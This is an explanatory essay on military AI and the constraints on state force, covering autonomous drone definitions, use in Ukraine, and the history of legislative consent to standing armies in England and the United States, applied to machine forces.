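# Legal and political constraints on military AI and human control over the use of force

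## Military AI and three ways to constrain it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work soldiers and analysts used to do, such as recognising vehicles in a video feed, sorting intercepted messages, steering a drone through the last seconds of its flight, and proposing what to strike next. Some of it runs in weapons and some in command posts. Police, border and interior forces can use much of the same technology. Together with the military, they make up a state's security forces, the armed organisations that use force at home.

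This section is about what can limit a government whose armed force depends less and less on people. That is a broader question than the one in much of the public debate about military AI, which concerns weapons that kill without a person's decision. A rule that keeps a person in charge of every weapon may do little to limit how that person uses it.

### Types of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The official United States definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they need no further input to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the classification depends on the operator's role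 in choosing and attacking the target, not on the sophistication of the software, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. WJLTA's *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (2021), a law-journal article, places Israel's Harpy drone between supervised and full autonomy. Crews commonly program specific objectives into the Harpy before launch, but it can then circle for up to two and a half hours, which leaves part of the outcome open. McAuliffe's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) counts Russia's more recent V2U attack drone as an autonomous weapon already in the field.

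A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Fire-and-forget missiles are a standard example. A cheaper one is the "last-mile" guidance that Ukrainian forces fit to small attack drones, which pilots otherwise steer using video from an onboard camera. The pilot flies the drone near the target and selects it, then software tracks the target and flies the remaining distance, even if jamming has cut the radio link. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which draws on research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, this raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine. One company sells a module for $50 to $100. The CSIS researchers relied on interviews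 with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom have a commercial interest in the technology, but even a much smaller gain would explain why the modules are in mass production.

A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments to a person who makes the formal decision, and does not fire weapons itself. Ukraine's Delta platform, which is already in use, combines reports from many sources into a shared picture of the battlefield. One source is Zvook, a network of acoustic sensors that identifies drones by their sound at up to 4.8 kilometres and sends the result to Delta within 12 seconds. People then decide how to respond to the drone.

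Many existing weapons meet more than one definition, depending on the mode in which they operate. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes this point with the example of C-RAM, an air-defence gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The American definitions may change, since President Trump ordered an updated version of the directive that contains them in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks the definitions need updating but not replacing, while granting that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

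### What is in use in late 2026

Drones are widely used on the battlefield in Ukraine, and people fly most of them. About 200,000 remotely controlled drones are launched there each month, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article by the retired American general David Petraeus and the analyst Isaac Flanagan, as summarised in Adevărul's *Un nou tip de război se derulează în Ucraina*. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only ground robots and drones, with no Ukrainian casualties. Ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. But, as The Decoder stresses, unmanned systems are not necessarily autonomous. In a comparable operation in December 2024, people steered every ground robot by remote control.

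Drones with AI on board are a much smaller group. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, equal to about half of one percent of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. According to McAuliffe, they were still a small share of the millions deployed as of September 2026. Jamming is the main reason to want more of them. When a drone loses satellite navigation or its control channel, software can keep it on course and find the target again. Yet the Ukrainian specialists in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* do not expect the operator to disappear soon. One of them explains that a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself may develop an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

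As far as anyone outside the armed forces can tell, weapons that pick their own targets are in use, but rarely. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at United Nations talks in November 2026 said armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out. These activists campaign against such weapons, so they have no motive to play down their spread. Individual reports vary in quality. In a Straits Times opinion column, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Cory Alpert says only that Ukrainian Hornet drones are reported to be striking supply routes around Mariupol without human intervention.

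The evidence is better for a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because specialists recovered the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, relaying *The New York Times*, reports that Russian operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station. In the final stretch, the software selected the object to hit, apparently because its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. The definitions are hard to apply here, because whether the weapon was semi-autonomous depends on whether the target was the petrol station, which a person chose, or a propane tank, which the software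 chose.

The United States denies using AI in this way. In June 2026 a Pentagon official stated that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, includes the statement and describes revised targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April but not published. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it, and states that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In June, though, the Pentagon was fielding decision support, in the form of a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster. Humanoid robot soldiers are further off, though the company Foundation has sent some to Ukraine for testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies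 on the battlefield?* (2026), an opinion column.

### Why the subject arises now

Using force has always required many people to cooperate. The American military has roughly 1.3 million people on active duty, nearly 800,000 in the reserves and National Guard, and another 680,000 civilian employees, according to the law professor Brooks (2025) in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*. A government has to recruit these people, pay them and keep them willing, and their power to refuse has been one of the limits on what rulers can do. Machines reduce the number of people needed, and Ukraine shows how quickly this can happen, though its motive is a shortage of soldiers and not fear of their disobedience. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an outnumbered army whose front line is increasingly held by machines. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities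 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the purpose of the country's AI programme as involving fighters less directly while making the force more effective. Behind the front, the platform Griselda processes intercepted Russian communications, and its founder claims that it replaces 99 percent of the human work in transcribing them. Drones still need pilots, technicians and factories, so this is not yet an army without people. But guidance software that works without a skilled pilot removes one more person whose cooperation a commander used to need, and a government with worse motives than Ukraine's could buy the same software.

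### War and policing

The law on using force in war is very different from the law on using force at home. In an armed conflict, a soldier may attack an enemy fighter simply for being one, without warning him or trying to arrest him first. The law forbids attacks on civilians, and on military targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The people a police officer faces keep their ordinary rights, including the right to a trial, and she may generally use lethal force only when someone's life is in danger and less harmful means would not be enough.

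The same drone can therefore be lawful in war but unlawful in policing. Its software would also have to make different judgments. In war, a system can at least look for a category of object, such as a tank or a rocket launcher. In policing, the legal question is usually what a particular person is about to do, which a system can't determine by matching images against a library of targets.

Governments do not always keep the two settings apart. In June 2025 the Trump administration sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles to support its immigration policy, in roles that federal civilian staff normally fill, and it later deployed Guard troops in Washington, D.C. Brooks describes the legality of these deployments as hotly contested. The stricter rules on force can apply even to troops trained and equipped for war, because their presence alone does not make a city a battlefield.

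Rules on autonomous weapons may also apply to only one ministry. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* applies only to organisations within that department. It would not cover a border agency or a city police force that bought the same armed drone as the military.

### Consent, legal limits and human control

Consent, one of several distinct constraints on a force of this kind, concerns who agreed that the force may exist and be used. In a constitutional state, an elected assembly normally gives this consent by passing a statute or approving funds. The framers of the United States Constitution had lived under British troops and regarded the military as the main threat to their new republic. They made the president commander in chief but left it to Congress to declare war and to raise, support and make rules for the forces. Brooks reads this division as a deliberate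 attempt to reduce that threat.

Legal limits forbid a military force from doing certain things, no matter who commands it. For example, a deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful even if the legislature approves it unanimously. These limits work only if a court, a military lawyer, or the soldier who receives the order applies them.

Human control concerns which person decides on an attack and can stop it. US Department of Defense policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what level is appropriate. Many campaigners and governments want a stricter standard. How strict the standard is matters a great deal for the safety of civilians near a target, but has less bearing on who may command the force.

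Human control over a weapon does not ensure legislative consent or compliance with legal limits. Suppose a president assembles a drone force that no legislature has authorised. He studies each file, watches each video feed, personally approves every strike and can call back any drone until the last moment. He has very tight control but no legislative consent, and whether he stays within the legal limits depends on whom he attacks. Conversely, a legislature could openly debate, authorise and fund a weapon that seeks targets beyond the reach of any radio signal, where no person could stop it.

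Human control of a weapon does not guarantee democratic control of the person who controls it. Democratic control means that others can deny that person money, overrule him, remove him from office or put him on trial. A weapon under full human control can still serve a ruler whom nobody can check. In practice, a rule requiring human control can also support democratic control. If a separate officer had to examine each strike, the ruler would again depend a little on the cooperation of people who might refuse. The rule would restore almost none of that dependence if one loyal official could approve a thousand strikes in an afternoon.

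Similarly, civilians can control the military without that control being democratic. Early in his second term President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, along with other senior officers. Brooks finds this a disturbing break with the past, but she has no doubt that civilians control the military. She thinks newer means of coercion, including AI and disinformation, are more urgent threats to democracy, and argues that a narrow focus on relations between civilian leaders and the military obscures them.

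Officials in a hurry may also find consent the easiest constraint to postpone. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for drone warfare, requires authorisation by statute. But its organisers wrote in November 2026 that if Congress did not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

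## Legislative consent to a standing army in England and the United States

The idea that a military command needs a statute to authorize it comes from a long dispute over standing armies in seventeenth-century England. A standing army is a permanent, paid, full-time force that a government keeps in peacetime, whereas a militia consists of ordinary citizens called up when needed. In 1689 the English Parliament declared it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and a century later the Americans wrote their own version of the rule into the Constitution.

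A legislature can withhold the money to pay an army's soldiers and the legal power to punish those who desert or disobey. The English Parliament granted both for short periods only, while the Americans put a time limit only on the money.

### Cromwell's army and James II's

The English learned to fear armies from one that Parliament itself had created. In the civil war against Charles I, members of Parliament commanded its forces, and some of them fought half-heartedly. In April 1645 Parliament passed the Self-Denying Ordinance, which dismissed its members from their commands, and the New Model Army took shape under officers who were mostly not aristocrats. The new army won the war, but in 1648 it refused Parliament's order to disband and expelled the members it thought hostile, in what became known as Pride's Purge. Oliver Cromwell, backed by the army, then dissolved one Parliament after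 another. Fletcher, in *Strict Subordination* (2023), a legal history of civilian control, treats this as the standard example of civilian control failing, and thinks the American founders saw it the same way.

Cromwell also limited Parliament's control over the army's pay. *Writings on Standing Armies* (Womersley, 2020), an edition of the main pamphlets on the subject, points out that Cromwell's written constitution of 1653, the Instrument of Government, provided a "constant yearly Revenue" for 10,000 horsemen and dragoons and 20,000 foot soldiers. Parliament could not reduce this revenue without his consent.

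After the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament passed no law against standing armies for 25 years. It saw no need for one, since it could refuse to fund any increase. But James II, who became king in 1685, managed his revenues so well that he could maintain an army out of them, although Parliament had never given him money for that purpose, as Daniel Defoe explained in his 1698 pamphlet *An Argument Showing, That a Standing Army, With Consent of Parliament*. Parliament's control of funding had restrained his predecessors partly because they were extravagant.

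### The Bill of Rights and the Mutiny Acts

James fled in 1688 when the Dutch prince William of Orange invaded, and Parliament offered the crown to William and his wife Mary. In the *Bill of Rights* of 1689, Parliament listed James's offences, which included keeping a standing army in peacetime without its consent and unlawfully quartering soldiers (lodging them with civilians). The operative clause, reprinted in the documentary collection *The Founders' Constitution*, provides that raising or keeping a standing army within the kingdom in peacetime, "unless it be with consent of parliament, is against law".

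This short clause sets no penalty for a king who ignores it, does not explain what counts as consent, and applies only in peacetime. Womersley notes that it also covers only "this kingdom", which meant England, so it did not stop the king from keeping soldiers in Ireland.

The Mutiny Acts gave Parliament a more practical hold over the army. Early in 1689 a regiment revolted against the new monarchs, and Parliament hurriedly passed *An Act for punishing Officers or Soldiers who shall Mutiny or Desert*. In the preamble Parliament restated that nobody could suffer "any kinde of punishment by Martiall Law", or any punishment at all except by the judgment of his peers under the known laws of the country. The king needed the act because without it a military court had no authority in peacetime to punish a soldier for leaving his regiment, and an officer who had him shot would himself have broken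 the law.

Parliament made a narrow exception. From 12 April 1689, a court-martial could punish mutiny, sedition and desertion, with death if necessary. The court needed at least thirteen officers, all captains or above, and nine of the thirteen had to agree to a death sentence. Soldiers remained subject to the ordinary courts for everything else. The exception was to last until 10 November 1689 "and noe longer".

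After that date the courts-martial would lose their power unless Parliament passed another act. Parliament could do so only while sitting, and only the king could summon it. So a king who wanted a disciplined army had to bring Parliament back, and once assembled, its members could air grievances and bargain over taxes. Because the king's authority over his soldiers would expire if he did nothing, the arrangement did not depend on anyone catching him in a breach of the Bill of Rights.

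Parliament used the renewals to keep the terms short. *An Act for continuing Two former Acts for punishing Officers and Soldiers*, passed in 1694, ran for one year from 10 April 1695. Parliament also added detail over time, and *An Act for punishing of Officers and Soldiers that shall mutiny* (1701) regulated how the army counted, paid and housed its men. It gave civilians a part in checking how large the army was and where it slept. A dishonest officer could draw pay for soldiers who did not exist, so the act required the mayor or another local magistrate to attend every muster, and no muster roll was valid without his signature. An officer who made a false muster lost his post and owed £100. Constables could lodge soldiers in inns and alehouses but not in a private house without the occupier's consent, and an officer who threatened a constable over this also lost his post.

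Parliament renewed the act yearly for most of its life, as Fletcher describes. The one long gap began in April 1698, when Parliament let the act expire, and lasted until February 1702. (The statute gives the later date as February 1701 because the English year then began in March.) For almost four years, military courts had no statutory power to punish soldiers in England in peacetime.

The army held together. It was small by then, and Parliament kept voting its pay. Parliament revived the act because another war with France was approaching, which began in May 1702. The episode suggests that the power to punish gave Parliament less control over the army than the mechanism implies. A few thousand men in garrison can manage for some time without courts-martial, but they would not have stayed for four years without pay. An army about to fight on the Continent probably could not have managed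 without courts-martial.

### Trenchard against Defoe

The gap in the Mutiny Acts fell during the most thorough debate yet over whether Parliament's consent was a sufficient check on a standing army. In September 1697 the Treaty of Ryswick ended nine years of war with France. William expected the war to resume, and he wanted to keep his army of at least 87,000 experienced soldiers.

William could now pay for a standing army in a way earlier kings could not. According to figures that Womersley quotes, the war had cost about £5.5 million a year, more than three times what the government had typically spent each year under James II. To pay for it, the government had created regular taxes and learned to borrow against them. William now had an army living on taxation, an idea the political theorist James Harrington had dismissed as recently as 1656 as "a mere fancy", because people would come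 to hate whoever taxed them for it. William's opponents therefore objected to the expense as well as the danger, and the objection to the expense probably won them more votes.

John Trenchard and Walter Moyle opened the attack in October 1697 with a pamphlet arguing that any standing army was inconsistent with a free government. They described the English constitution as a balance between the king, the Lords and the Commons that held only because each needed the others. The king needed money, so he had to call Parliament, where members could complain freely and bring powerful offenders to account. A king with an army would no longer need to ask Parliament for money. Trenchard and Moyle believed that most nations of Europe had lost their liberty in this way, and that the English had kept theirs because of the sea around them rather than any wisdom of their own. On the title page they printed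 the Roman poet Horace's version of a fable in which a horse asks a man to help it drive off a stag and then can never get him off its back.

Supporters of the army replied that Parliament still controlled its funding. Trenchard and Moyle agreed that this would protect the country as long as it remained true, but thought that nobody would dare refuse money to a king with an army, since the army could itself be used to raise money. They considered 20,000 men dangerous, or even fewer than half that, because a population facing such a force could not resist without foreign help. On this view, Parliament's consent is no safeguard, because once the army exists, Parliament is no longer free to withdraw its consent.

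Defoe replied more than once. In *Reflections on a late Scandalous Pamphlet*, signed D.F., he insisted that 20,000 men could not enslave the Commons of England. His longer pamphlet of 1698 rests on a close reading of the Bill of Rights. Defoe pointed out that the Bill forbade standing armies in peacetime only if Parliament had not consented, so an army with consent must be lawful. The Bill did not define consent, so he supplied a definition. Parliament had to consent explicitly, by passing an act and not merely by failing to object, and the army could continue "no longer than such Explicite Consent shall limit and appoint".

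He also denied that an army could take the money it needed. Charles I had to dismiss an army because he could not pay it, then had to call a Parliament to pay off the Scots. Charles II let Parliament disband his army almost against his will. Several kings had tried to raise money without Parliament, but always under some pretence of law, and none had dared to send soldiers to collect it, not even James II, who had the largest and best-disciplined army.

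Defoe did not accept that a militia was safe either. The only case he knew of soldiers openly using force to destroy English liberties involved the London militia. During a disputed election of sheriffs, a company of these part-time soldiers, most of them citizens of London, occupied the Guildhall and shut out the voters. He also told his opponents that if a small army could enslave England, the militia must be useless and the country needed an army to defend it, whereas if the militia was any good, a small army could do no harm.

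Defoe's argument has two weaknesses. First, he admitted that James II had kept an army without any grant for it, and concluded that giving a king money is the same as giving him men. He thereby conceded that consent to an army means little if the king has enough money for other purposes. Second, he answered the example of Cromwell by arguing that a large army might turn out a Parliament but a small one could not, and that Parliament would never agree to an army too big for it to control. Here he was predicting that future Parliaments would judge well, although Parliament itself had raised the New Model Army.

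Events still favoured Trenchard in the short run. The Commons voted to disband every soldier raised since 1680, when Charles II had kept no more than 7,000 in England. William at first refused to cut the army that far, and Trenchard argued against a standing army again in *A Short History of Standing Armies in England*. The king eventually gave way and even lost his Dutch guards. Trenchard had claimed that a Parliament facing 20,000 soldiers could not say no, but this Parliament refused the king. William, however, depended on Parliament more than most kings, since he owed it his crown and would soon need its taxes for another war.

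Over the next century the English stopped worrying about a standing army. In 1738 Lord Chesterfield told the House of Lords that a standing army was the machine that riveted chains on a free people. In 1754 he recommended the subject to his son as a suitable exercise in public speaking. The historian Macaulay, whom Fletcher quotes, recalled that the yearly debate on the Mutiny Bill became an occasion for young members to give their first speeches. In the *Mutiny Act 1827* Parliament still stated that a standing army without its consent was illegal, and it consented to 87,359 men, about as many as William had wanted in 1697. That figure excluded the regiments in the East India Company's territories.

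### The American version

The American colonists learned the same arguments from the English pamphlets, and from 1768 they could apply them to British soldiers in Boston. When the governor of Massachusetts, Francis Bernard, complained that he could not control riots over the new customs duties, the British commander in North America, Thomas Gage, reminded him that troops could act against a riot only if the civil authorities asked for them, and that even then they were "under the Command of the Civil Power". Two regiments landed in Boston that autumn, and their presence worsened relations with the townspeople.

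In the Declaration of Independence (1776), the colonists accused George III of keeping standing armies among them in peacetime "without the Consent of our legislatures". Parliament had consented to the British army every year, but the colonists elected nobody to Parliament, and their objection was that their own legislatures had not consented. They also accused the king of making the military "independent of and superior to the Civil power", of quartering large bodies of troops among them, and of protecting soldiers from punishment by mock trials.

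Virginia had already addressed some of this in its Declaration of Rights of June 1776. The declaration called a militia the natural defence of a free state and advised against standing armies in peacetime. It also required that the military "should be under strict subordination to, and governed by, the civil power". Fletcher traces this language to English debates, including a 1740 speech in which Lord Chancellor Hardwicke wanted the army under "the strictest subordination" to civil authority. Forty-eight state constitutions now contain a clause of this kind.

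The state clauses, unlike the Bill of Rights, govern who commands an armed force. They leave the legislature to decide whether the force should exist. Fletcher argues that they also prohibit private armies, since a group that answers to no civil authority can't be subordinate to it. A Virginia court agreed in 2018, in a case about the armed groups that had attended a far-right rally in Charlottesville. The clauses could also be read more narrowly, as binding only the government's own forces. Several states asked for a similar clause in the federal Constitution but did not get one.

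The Constitution of 1787 does not ban standing armies. Article I gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, "but no Appropriation of Money to that Use" may run for more than two years. An appropriation is a law that releases public money for a stated purpose and period. Congress also passes authorisations, which permit a programme but release no money, and these have no constitutional time limit. The two-year limit matches the term of the House of Representatives, so every new House has to decide again whether to pay for the army, and voters can replace its members if they dislike the decision.

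The US Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces without a time limit, so the powers of American courts-martial do not expire as those of English courts-martial did. The two-year limit on army appropriations does not apply to the navy, which the framers thought much less able to oppress people at home.

The executive branch has also read the word "armies" narrowly. In 1904 the solicitor general concluded that the two-year limit covered money for raising and supporting an army in the strict sense, but not money for its equipment. In 1948 the attorney general relied on that opinion to approve funds for military aircraft that would stay available until spent. Congress often funds weapons for more than two years at a time, which will matter more if weapons replace soldiers.

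The framers meant the militia clauses to make a large army unnecessary. Congress may organise, arm and discipline the militia, and call it out to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. The states keep the power to appoint its officers and to train it under rules set by Congress. Congress and the states therefore shared control of the country's main reserve of armed men.

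The Third Amendment followed in 1791. It forbids quartering soldiers in a house in peacetime without the owner's consent, and allows it in wartime only in a manner that the law prescribes. The rule protects householders and also supports legislative control of money. A government that could make private citizens house its soldiers could keep part of an army without an appropriation. Under the amendment, it must ask the legislature for money to pay for barracks.

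### Brutus and *The Federalist*

The dispute between Trenchard and Defoe resumed when the states debated whether to ratify the Constitution. An anonymous New York writer who called himself Brutus took Trenchard's side, with some modifications. In his tenth essay, published in January 1788, he warned that rulers might use a large army to keep themselves in power, or that the army might overthrow the government that had raised it and set up another under its own leader. Caesar had done this in Rome and Cromwell in England. Brutus thought the United States had come close to a military takeover at the end of the war of independence and had escaped because George Washington happened to be a patriot, and he did not want the country to rely on such luck again.

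Brutus would have allowed guards for arsenals, garrisons on the frontier, and an army to meet a threatened attack, but he wanted to require a two-thirds majority in both houses before Congress could raise troops in peacetime. This would have made a standing army harder to create than it is under the two-year rule, which makes creating one easy but requires Congress to keep agreeing to it.

Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year rule in No. 26 of *The Federalist*, the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the Constitution. Congress would have to debate the army at least once every two years and declare its position "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". Some members would always be eager to attack the majority, so the public would hear about any danger. Hamilton also thought that an army big enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so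 a conspiracy would have to survive several elections without anyone exposing it. Defoe had made the same argument, but without the role for voters. Hamilton's version assumes that the army would grow slowly and visibly.

In *Federalist* No. 46, Madison supposed that all this had failed, that voters kept electing traitors, and that the federal government had built the largest army the country could support and had its complete loyalty. On "the best computation", for which he gave no source, a country could keep no more than a hundredth of its population under arms, or a twenty-fifth of those able to fight. For the United States this came to between 25,000 and 30,000 soldiers. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, serving under officers they had chosen and organised by state governments they trusted. The militia would outnumber the army by between 17 and 20 to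 one.

Madison thought 30,000 soldiers could not subdue America, although Trenchard had thought 20,000 were enough to subdue England. The difference lies mostly in the resistance Madison expected an army to face. He relied on state governments to appoint officers and coordinate resistance, rather than on citizens owning guns, and he remarked that the peoples of Europe lacked such governments. His limit on the army's size also assumes that military strength depends on how many men a country can spare from other work. A government that could use machines in place of soldiers might not face the same limit.

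### What the vote still does

Americans on active duty are about 0.4 percent of the population, well below Madison's ceiling of one percent, but the rest of his calculation no longer holds because the militia has changed. Its organised part is now the National Guard, which Congress largely funds and equips, and which also serves as a reserve of the federal forces. Even if every member of the Guard and the other reserves sided with the states, the active force would outnumber them by more than three to two.

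Congress has meanwhile accepted a permanent army as fully as Parliament did. Every year it passes a defence authorisation and votes money for the forces, and members argue about amounts and bases but hardly ever about whether to have an army. Brutus would have seen this as confirming his prediction. Hamilton could answer that the people's representatives considered the question every year and kept approving the army, which is a kind of consent, even if they gave it little thought.

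The threat behind the rule was that the army would cease to exist if the legislature did nothing. That threat is no longer very credible, since few members of Congress would let soldiers go unpaid. Presidents can also get around it. When appropriations lapsed in October 2025, the Trump administration paid the troops with about $8 billion in leftover funds that Congress had appropriated for research. James II also paid an army with money that Parliament had granted for other purposes.

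The vote still lets Congress attach conditions to the money. In 1973 Congress forbade the use of any funds for combat in or over Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam after 15 August, and the American bombing of Cambodia stopped on that date. To get their money each year, the armed forces must also publish figures and send officials to explain them, much as the act of 1701 required officers to muster their men in front of a mayor. These powers work only while an army needs regular sums that it can't get elsewhere, and for three centuries armies have needed them mainly because soldiers expect to be paid.

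## Whether consent rules can limit a force of machines

The English and American rules assumed that an army consists of people, who need regular pay and stay at their posts partly because officers may lawfully punish them for leaving. They also assumed that a country's population limits the size of its army, that raising an army takes years and happens in public, and that armed citizens can outnumber the army. Machines weaken each of these assumptions, although the last had failed long before armed drones existed. But machines also require things that a legislature can refuse to provide.

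### Pay and upkeep

A soldier costs a government about as much in his tenth year as in his first, while most of a machine's cost can fall in the year of purchase. For example, an army of 100,000 soldiers at $100,000 each per year would cost $10 billion every year. Buying 100,000 machines at $100,000 each would also cost $10 billion, but only once. If annual upkeep were 10 percent of the purchase price, the machines would then cost $1 billion a year. Over ten years, the soldiers would cost $100 billion and the machines about $19 billion.

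Now suppose the legislature refuses all further money after the first year, and the government finds $8 billion left over from other programmes, as the Trump administration did for military pay in October 2025. That sum would pay the soldiers for less than ten months, but it would maintain the machines for eight years, or two presidential terms.

The example assumes that one machine does the work of one soldier and that no machines are destroyed. The second assumption fails in a serious war. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article on unmanned warfare, cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. At that rate, 100,000 machines would last ten months. Replacing them at the example's price would cost $12 billion a year, more than the soldiers' pay, though most of Ukraine's drones are far cheaper.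 A legislature therefore keeps most of its old power over a machine force fighting a capable enemy. It has much less power over a force that patrols a city or attacks people who can't shoot back. Critics of standing armies worried most about an army turned on its own country.

Even idle machines need spare parts and energy, and they need new software when opponents learn to jam or deceive them. Most also need a data link. Companies supply much of this, and a legislature can refuse the money or forbid the sale. This is the best reply to the view that consent rules no longer work. The Pentagon's plans support it because they call for a force that keeps adapting, which requires continued purchases. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drone warfare in September 2026, he said Ukraine had shown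 the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

These needs give a legislature varying degrees of control. Cutting off electricity is hardly practical, since bases have generators. A government can buy years of spare parts along with the original equipment. Software updates are harder to stockpile, because nobody knows in advance what they will have to fix, but a military could learn to write its own. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), both houses of Congress were considering "right-to-repair" terms in 2026. Such terms let the armed forces maintain equipment without going back to the manufacturer. They can save money and time, but they also make the military less dependent on suppliers that a law could restrict.

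An army's pay runs out unless Congress renews it, but a machine force that is already in the depots with its spare parts remains usable unless Congress passes a new law to stop it. In Just Security's *The Army Clause*, Scott Levy and Kevin McNellis explain this difference for long-term funding in general. Either house can end a programme by declining to renew money that is expiring, but both houses must agree to take back money that is already available, and they need two-thirds majorities if the president vetoes their decision.

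### Discipline and expiring software authorisations

A commander does not need courts-martial to keep machines at their posts, so a legislature could not control the machines by letting a law like the Mutiny Acts expire. The people who maintain and direct them may still be under military law, but there are fewer of these people, and some may be civilian contractors.

A legislature could try to rebuild the Mutiny Act in software. Each armed machine would check for a valid digital permit before releasing a weapon. An officer of the legislature would sign the permits with a secret key, and each would expire after a year unless the legislature voted to renew it. The machine could check the signature and date by itself, so the system would work even if an enemy jammed the radio.

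The lapse of such a permit would take effect much faster than the lapse of the original acts did. The English army survived for almost four years after the acts lapsed in 1698, but machines without a valid permit would stop attacking at once. The legislature would therefore be reluctant to let a permit lapse, since the same machines might be defending the country, and an enemy who knew the date could plan around it. Legislators would probably want an exception for war, which would give a president a reason to claim that the country was at war.

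Legislators would also feel pressure to make renewal automatic, as they already do with funding. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill, would fund agencies automatically whenever Congress missed its deadline, for 14 days at a time, with no limit on renewals. *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot* (Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell, 2026) argues that the bill would violate the two-year limit on army appropriations, because it could fund an army indefinitely without another vote. In the 1980s Congress's auditors defended a similar plan, arguing that each renewal would count as a new appropriation. The paper replies that, under later Supreme Court decisions, only an act that both houses pass and send to the president can count as one.

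A more basic weakness of the software permit is that the executive has the machines. A permit works only if the armed forces cannot remove the check, yet the people who repair a weapon usually must be able to replace its chips and software. A president who wanted to ignore the expiry date would need a few skilled engineers, whereas an English king without a Mutiny Act needed thousands of soldiers to stay voluntarily. A law could make removing the check a crime and let inspectors examine the machines. That would give the engineers a reason to refuse, although prosecutors who answer to the president would decide whether to charge them. Expiring permits would probably help against a legislature's inattention and against officials who stretch the law without openly breaking it, but they would do little against a president prepared to break it.

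### Numbers, speed and visibility

Madison's ceiling of one percent of the population does not apply to machines, whose numbers depend on factories, components and money. President Zelenskyy set a target of one million drones for 2024, and Ukraine made about twice as many. But most of these drones need pilots, so population still limits how many a country can use at once. That limit weakens only as software replaces pilots. Vincent reports that the Pentagon is creating new career paths for "autonomous warfighters", which suggests that it expects to keep needing people.

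A legislature could limit a force of machines by controlling production. In *Lichter v. United States*, the Supreme Court described Congress's power over war supplies as "no less clear and sweeping" than its power to conscript soldiers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024). Congress could therefore cap purchases of armed machines or require manufacturers to report every sale. Unlike the limit set by population, these controls would require Congress to pass a law and keep it in force.

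Governments can also commit money much faster than Hamilton assumed when he argued that a dangerous army would take years to build. In July 2025 Congress gave the Defense Department about $152 billion through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, outside the annual appropriations. Almost a year later the department had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. By the end of September 2026 it had committed 97.5 percent, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports, which implies that it committed some $70 billion in roughly the last few months before the November elections. Only part of the money was for drones, but a government could buy a machine force at the same speed.

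Large purchases leave traces in budgets and contracts, and members of Congress can ask about them in public, but they can't see everything. The Senate appropriators' bill for 2027 includes a $2.1 billion "classified adjustment" for space launches, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Defense Daily also reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House, and work with it, when Congress asks them about their work. Congress would need to know more than what was purchased, because a software update can change what a drone does without any new purchase.

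### Armed citizens

Even without autonomy, advanced weapons had made Madison's last safeguard, a militia far larger than the army, almost meaningless. Brooks lists the military's fighter planes, bombers, submarines, tanks and nuclear warheads, which no militia of the kind Madison described could match. Autonomous machines would also remove the hope that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd of fellow citizens.

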